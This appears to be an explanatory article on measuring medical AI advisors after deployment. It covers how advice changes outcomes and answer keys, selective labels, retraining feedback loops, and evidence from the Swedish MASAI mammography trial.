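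Some decisions require more than one risk estimate. A doctor considering ECMO, for example, needs to know the patient's chance of survival both with and without it. A patient whose chance would rise from 0% to 9% has more to gain than one whose chance would rise from 80% to 82%, despite having a much worse prognosis. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend estimating both chances, an approach called *prediction under intervention*. Ideally it uses data from large randomised trials, which may not exist for the patients in question.

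### Learning from untreated patients

Once the alarm is in use, the hospital no longer sees what would have happened to most flagged patients without treatment. It could look at the flagged patients left untreated, but they may be healthier than those the staff treated. Suppose 50 of 100 flagged patients are severely ill, with an untreated risk of 80%, and 50 are mildly ill, with a risk of 40%. Staff treat 45 of the severe cases and 15 of the mild ones. Of the 40 patients left untreated, about 18 deteriorate, which gives a hit rate of 45% instead of the true 60%.

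If the hospital recorded severity, it could weight the two groups, as the clinic did with its easy and hard cases, and get 60% again. The same limits apply. The rate for severe cases would come from only five people, and weighting can't correct for anything the doctors didn't write down, such as how grey the patient looked.

Boeken and colleagues propose a way to estimate outcomes under usual care, without the alarm, when the hospital has recorded patients' treatments but not how they fared. This could help when outcomes take years to appear. The hospital first uses records from patients seen with the alarm to estimate how the outcome depends on a patient's condition and treatment. It then applies that relationship to patients seen without the alarm. The method works only if the recorded information captures every way the alarm affects patients. For example, the estimate could be wrong if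 the alarm also led nurses to check on flagged patients more often and nobody recorded the extra checks. Boeken and colleagues tested the method on simulated data.

### Withholding the advice at random

A hospital can avoid these assumptions by hiding the alarm for a random selection of flagged patients while still recording its output. The alarm's hit rate among these patients estimates its accuracy under usual care, which is 51% in the example. It doesn't measure the 60% untreated risk, because doctors still treat some of these patients on their own initiative.

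With 100 patients in the hidden group, the hit rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but about 18 more patients would deteriorate than if staff had seen the alarm. Withholding the alarm does more harm the more useful it is, so the best time for such a test is before anyone knows whether the alarm helps. A late test may also mislead if staff have come to depend on the alarm.

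Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best way to find out whether a model is safe to use is a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors, wards or hospitals. If the sites without access run the model but hide its predictions from staff, the trial can also measure its accuracy under usual care. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients or treatments may have changed enough to make the model out of date.

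### Testing whether a prediction changes the outcome

Before building a model, an organisation may want to know whether predictions affect the outcome at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test called OPAB (Outcome Performativity A/B Detection). It assigns each case a "yes" or "no" prediction by a coin flip, then checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. The coin flip is essential because a real model gives "yes" to people who already differ from those who get "no", so their outcomes would differ even if nobody saw the predictions.

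In the simplest version, the number of cases needed in each group is

*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

where *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. For patients with an untreated risk of 60%, suppose a "no" leads to no treatment and a "yes" leads staff to act 90% of the time. The rates are 60% and 33%, and *N* is about 26. If staff act on only 20% of "yes" predictions, the rates are 60% and 54%, and *N* is about 523.

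These numbers are too small for a reliable test. The formula gives the size at which the average result just reaches statistical significance, so a test of that size would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases, or about 54 and 1,070 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where an effect is too weak to detect with the available cases.

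They tried the test on data from a Japanese online fashion shop that placed recommended items in random positions on the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that even with samples of 100,000, the test detected it in only 52% of attempts. This shows how the statistics behave on real records, but an item's position on a page isn't really a prediction about the customer.

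The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a "yes" helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, the test's two groups will have the same average outcome. So a negative result doesn't prove that predictions have no effect on outcomes, though a positive one is good evidence that they do. Slow or wrongly recorded outcomes add further errors.

In medicine, the greater problem is that the test would give doctors false information. A coin flip would label some very sick patients as safe and expose some healthy ones to needless treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests may be unethical, and suggest that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model where nobody can test for a subtle effect in an acceptable way. A hospital that already has a model can avoid giving doctors false predictions by randomly hiding the model's real ones, as described above. *Identifying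 Predictions That Influence the Future: Detecting Performative Concept Drift in Data Streams* (2024) addresses the related problem of finding such effects while a model is already running.

### What regulators ask hospitals and developers to monitor

Boeken and colleagues cite a review by Wu and colleagues of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2020, which found hardly any evaluations after deployment. The FDA's later guiding principles call for monitoring throughout a product's life and let developers describe some future updates in advance, so they don't need new approval for each one. The European Medicines Agency also recommends planned monitoring in its paper on AI in the development and use of medicines.

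But in an April 2025 article, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring described in these documents focused mainly on predictive performance. An alarm that prevents harm could fail such a check, while a model like the one at the cancer centre could pass if the check used only the AUROC. Balcarcel and colleagues note a similar gap in TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models. It doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

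A hospital needs to record at least whether staff acted on each flag and what happened to every patient, flagged or not. Suppose the hit rate falls from 54% to 33%. If the share of flags acted on has risen from 20% to 90%, better use of the alarm could explain the whole fall. If staff still act on 20%, the alarm is more likely to be flagging patients at lower risk than before. This can happen for reasons unrelated to the alarm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one sepsis system in Amusa and colleagues' review produced 43% more alerts than before, and the hospital temporarily switched it off.

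Patients' outcomes matter more than the hit rate, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the advice. After the University of California, San Diego, introduced an alarm called COMPOSER, deaths in hospital among its patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Nurses usually accepted the alerts, which makes a benefit plausible. But the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so other changes in care could explain some of the fall.

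## What if the answer key depends on decisions the advisor influenced?

Advice can change the record of an outcome even when it doesn't change the outcome. An AI's reading of an X-ray doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia, but the hospital records the diagnosis a doctor made after seeing that reading. If the hospital later scores the AI against those diagnoses, it is partly comparing the AI with itself.

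Suppose an advisor reads X-rays for pneumonia and is right on 80% of them. Doctors reading alone are right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's. Once they have the advisor, they copy its answer on some X-rays and read the rest themselves. They agree with it on 74% of the X-rays they read themselves, because both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%.

| Share of X-rays on which doctors copy the advice | Advisor's true accuracy | Recorded diagnoses that are right | Advisor's measured accuracy |
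|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 50% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 97% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The advisor makes the same mistakes in every row. Its measured accuracy is too low at first because the doctors' own mistakes count against it. By the end it is too high because the doctors have copied the advisor's mistakes into the answer key. A manager who saw the score rise from 74% to 97% might conclude that doctors could check the advice less, even though the records were getting worse.

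### The same labels, scored twice

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 online workers. The main task was to decide which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme went into the answer key if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The researchers scored each model's labels with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones.

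| Who made the answer key | GPT-4's score | Llama 3.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw no suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were identical in both rows, so the higher scores can't reflect better models. The lower scores aren't necessarily correct, though, because the themes are a matter of interpretation and the suggestions may have helped some people notice themes they would have missed.

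GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. The workers found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in four excerpts without the suggestions and in 19 with them.

Measuring how much labellers agree, a common way to check an answer key, would have been misleading here. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen them, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. The workers agreed more because they had all seen the same suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better than online workers do.

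### When the next model learns from assisted decisions

A company may use the same records to train its next model. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses what happens if it does this repeatedly. Experts make decisions with the help of a model, the company trains a new model to imitate those decisions, and the experts then use the new model. The right answers never change, but the company doesn't know them.

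Their main tool is the *collaborative characteristic function*. It takes the quality of a model, *u*, and gives the average quality of the decisions that people make with that model, *f*(*u*). If each new model imitates those decisions perfectly, its quality equals theirs:

quality of the next model = *f*(quality of the current model)

Suppose that *f*(*u*) = 0.46 + 0.5*u* and that the company starts with a model of quality 0.70.

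| Version | Quality of the model | Quality of decisions made with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| After many updates | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The next model will be better than the current one if people's decisions are better than the current model's, and worse if their decisions are worse. The process stops only when the two are equally good, which Sühr and colleagues call a *stable point*. In this example, each update halves the remaining distance to 0.92.

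Quality also moves toward the stable point when it starts above it. A model that started at 0.98 would fall to 0.95 after one update and 0.935 after two, so retraining it on its users' decisions would make an excellent model worse. With a less favourable function, such as *f*(*u*) = 0.3 + 0.5*u*, a model that started at 0.90 would fall to 0.75, then 0.675, and eventually 0.60. Some functions have several stable points, and the quality of the first model can then determine where the process ends.

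The company can't tell whether quality is rising or falling. Each new model matches the decisions it learned from, so it scores 100% against them in either case.

### The knapsack experiment

To estimate a real function of this kind, Sühr and colleagues needed a task with known right answers. They chose the knapsack problem, in which people see 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and try to pick the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The problem is hard for people, but a computer can find the best solution. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. The study was completed by 1,408 people in the UK, and the researchers analysed data from 1,289 after excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button.

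People without advice achieved 90.9% of the maximum value on average. Others saw solutions from one of six models, whose own averages ranged from 72% to 92%. People with the weakest model achieved 89.4%, more than 17 percentage points above the model's own average. People with the strongest model achieved 92.6%, only about half a point above its average, a difference that could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%. If the function were a straight line between those two results, a company starting with the weakest model would reach that level in about two updates.

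Some people submitted solutions worse than the advice, even though the screen showed the value of both. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses has no such values to compare. People followed the better models more often, but when they didn't, their own solution was more likely to be worse than the advice. If they had always submitted the better of the two, the whole function would have been higher, and so would the stable point.

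Paying people for good solutions made no detectable difference. The average was 89.7% with no bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with bonuses of up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. However, the researchers varied the bonus only for people without advice. They assume that pay would have no larger effect with advice than without, and infer that it wouldn't change how well people use a model.

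### How far to trust the 92%

The figure of 92% is also the quality of the strongest model that Sühr and colleagues tested, so people might have improved on a better model too. When the researchers instead counted how often people found the best possible solution, they found no stable point within the range they tested.

To save money, the researchers trained all six models on perfect solutions, so nobody in the experiment used a model that had learned from other participants. A model that imitates people may make the same mistakes as people, and those could be harder for its users to catch.

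The theory also assumes that each model imitates people perfectly. If every new model in the earlier example were 2 points worse than the decisions it learned from, the models would settle at 0.88 instead of 0.92. Sühr and colleagues show that imperfect imitation can even turn steady improvement into decline.

Finally, the function has to stay the same over time, but people change. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters' unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in an early round of experiments to 82.7% in a later one. By then, the kind of AI help that had worked best no longer made a significant difference, and another kind, which showed raters the AI's judgements and confidence, made them less accurate. A function estimated in the early round would have given the wrong stable point for the later one.

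As of early December 2026, no known experiment had retrained an advisor over several rounds on decisions that real users made with its help. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 90% to 57% over ten rounds of feedback. The feedback was simulated too, so the result shows that a steep decline is possible but not that people would cause one.

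### Simulations with hospital records

Earlier simulations suggest what a hospital might notice during such a decline. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) repeatedly retrained models that predict deaths, using records of about 31,000 intensive care stays. When a model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation could enter a death in the records. The researchers had in mind a doctor who stops treatment because of the prediction, which would change the patient's actual outcome. But the arithmetic is the same if the doctor instead records a disease that the patient doesn't have.

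When the simulated doctors always believed the model, it wrongly flagged a growing share of survivors. In one test its AUROC barely changed, because it still ranked patients in much the same order. A hospital that checked only AUROC would therefore have missed the problem. The model worsened more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

The best practical remedy was to build the new training data without any of the cases the model had flagged. This crude approach worked almost as well as removing only the false entries, which a real hospital couldn't identify. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) likewise suggests that removing outcomes the model may have affected could help.

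Adam and colleagues also propose a warning sign, a jump after launch in the share of recorded cases that the model had flagged. This can be a false alarm, since the share also rises if the model helps doctors find real cases they used to miss.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) points out that silent deployment won't reveal the problem, because advice that nobody sees can't affect the records. For the same reason, the records from a silent run are a cleaner answer key than anything the hospital collects later.

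### Selective labels

Sometimes the record contains no answer, which is called the selective labels problem. In the Dane County trial, researchers couldn't observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Similarly, a hospital may find out whether a lump is cancer only if a doctor orders a biopsy, so an advisor that influences who gets a biopsy also influences which of its own mistakes people discover.

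Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and an advisor flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. Doctors biopsy everyone it flagged. Of the other 900 patients, they biopsy the 100 they are most worried about and find six more cancers. The records show 46 cancers, of which the advisor flagged 40, or 87%. The true figure is 80%, because the records miss four cancers. If the doctors came to trust the advisor enough to biopsy only the patients it flagged, the measured figure would be 100%.

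*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between answers that exist but are hidden and answers that never come to exist. A patient who had no biopsy still either has cancer or doesn't, and this may become clear later. But if a defendant stayed in jail, there was no behavior on release to observe, so the answer can't be found later.

Retraining on only the visible answers can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case turns out well. The company using it sees no other outcomes, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting available. The result can be arbitrarily far from the stable model the company would reach if it saw every outcome.

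### Filling in the missing answers

Most corrections assume cases without an answer resemble cases with one, once the researcher has allowed for everything in the records. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists the main methods. One is inverse-probability weighting, which the clinic used for its easy and hard cases. Another is *outcome regression*, which predicts each missing answer from similar cases with known answers. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two and work if either one is right. All of these methods also require every kind of patient to have some chance of a biopsy.

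A correction can make an estimate less accurate when its assumption is false. In the example, doctors found cancer in 6% of the unflagged patients they biopsied. If the records don't show why the doctors chose those patients, a researcher might apply the 6% to all 900 unflagged patients and estimate that the advisor missed 54 cancers. The corrected estimate would be that the advisor caught 43% of cancers, which is much further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 87%.

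A more cautious researcher could report a range. Doctors presumably biopsied the patients who worried them most, so at most 6% of the 800 patients without a biopsy should have cancer. That means they have between 0 and 48 cancers, and the advisor caught between 43% and 87% of the total, a wide range that includes the true value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives only a range when the decision-maker knew things that the records omit. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with the risk of especially bad outcomes, adds a way to calculate which missing answers would narrow the range most for their cost.

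Researchers can also use the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%. A researcher can start with the people the lenient judge released and remove those the advisor rates as highest risk, until the group left is 70% of that judge's defendants. Court records show how all of these people behaved after release, so the researcher can compare them with the people the strict judge released. This method avoids guessing outcomes, but it tests the advisor only on people the lenient judge released.

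If none of this works, experts can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment left their potential for recovery unknown. It scores the model separately on patients with a known outcome and those with only an expert's estimate, so readers can see how much of the result depends on opinion.

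### Expert panels and follow-up

A better answer key comes from people or events that the advice couldn't influence. One option is a *blinded panel* of experts who examine the same evidence without seeing the advice or the original doctor's decision. The blinding is essential, because the workers in Schroeder's experiment moved towards the AI's suggestions even though they reviewed every label individually. But a panel is expensive, its members may disagree, and it can't detect a disease that left no trace on the image.

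Follow-up means waiting to see whether the disease appears. In breast screening, doctors count *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Women usually discover them through symptoms, so counting them can reveal cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed. But not all of them are mistakes, because some grow quickly after the screening and others don't show up on a mammogram.

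Researchers can combine the two methods to separate mistakes from bad luck. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had two experienced radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The radiologists decided together whether each image had shown a cancer that someone should have spotted, minimal signs, or nothing. Follow-up had already established that the women had cancer, so the panel only had to judge whether it had been visible. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer may notice signs that were easy to overlook at the time.

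### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest completed test of this kind is a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists look for cancers. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

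An early analysis of about 80,000 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. It couldn't show how many cancers each group's screening had missed. For that, the researchers had to wait for the interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The table combines their figures with the trial's final detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

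| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that using AI wouldn't raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

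The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity is less independent of the AI than the interval cancer rate is, because it counts the cancers found at screening, and the AI influenced which ones the radiologists found. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. If all the extra cancers in the AI group had been like this, and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have risen from about 74% to 78% without any benefit to the women. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

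The trial measured how well radiologists and AI screened together, so it doesn't give the program's standalone accuracy. A Norwegian study shows how much that accuracy can depend on the answer key. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in Sweden with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. A hospital that scored the update only on cancers its radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, even though the newer version was no better at picking out interval cancers.

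Independent answers can therefore arrive after the developer has replaced the product, and they require very large trials because interval cancers are rare. England launched a trial in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the trial divided them equally between screening with and without AI, and found the same interval cancer rates as in Sweden, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.78 to 0.99, just narrow enough to show that AI had reduced the number of interval cancers.
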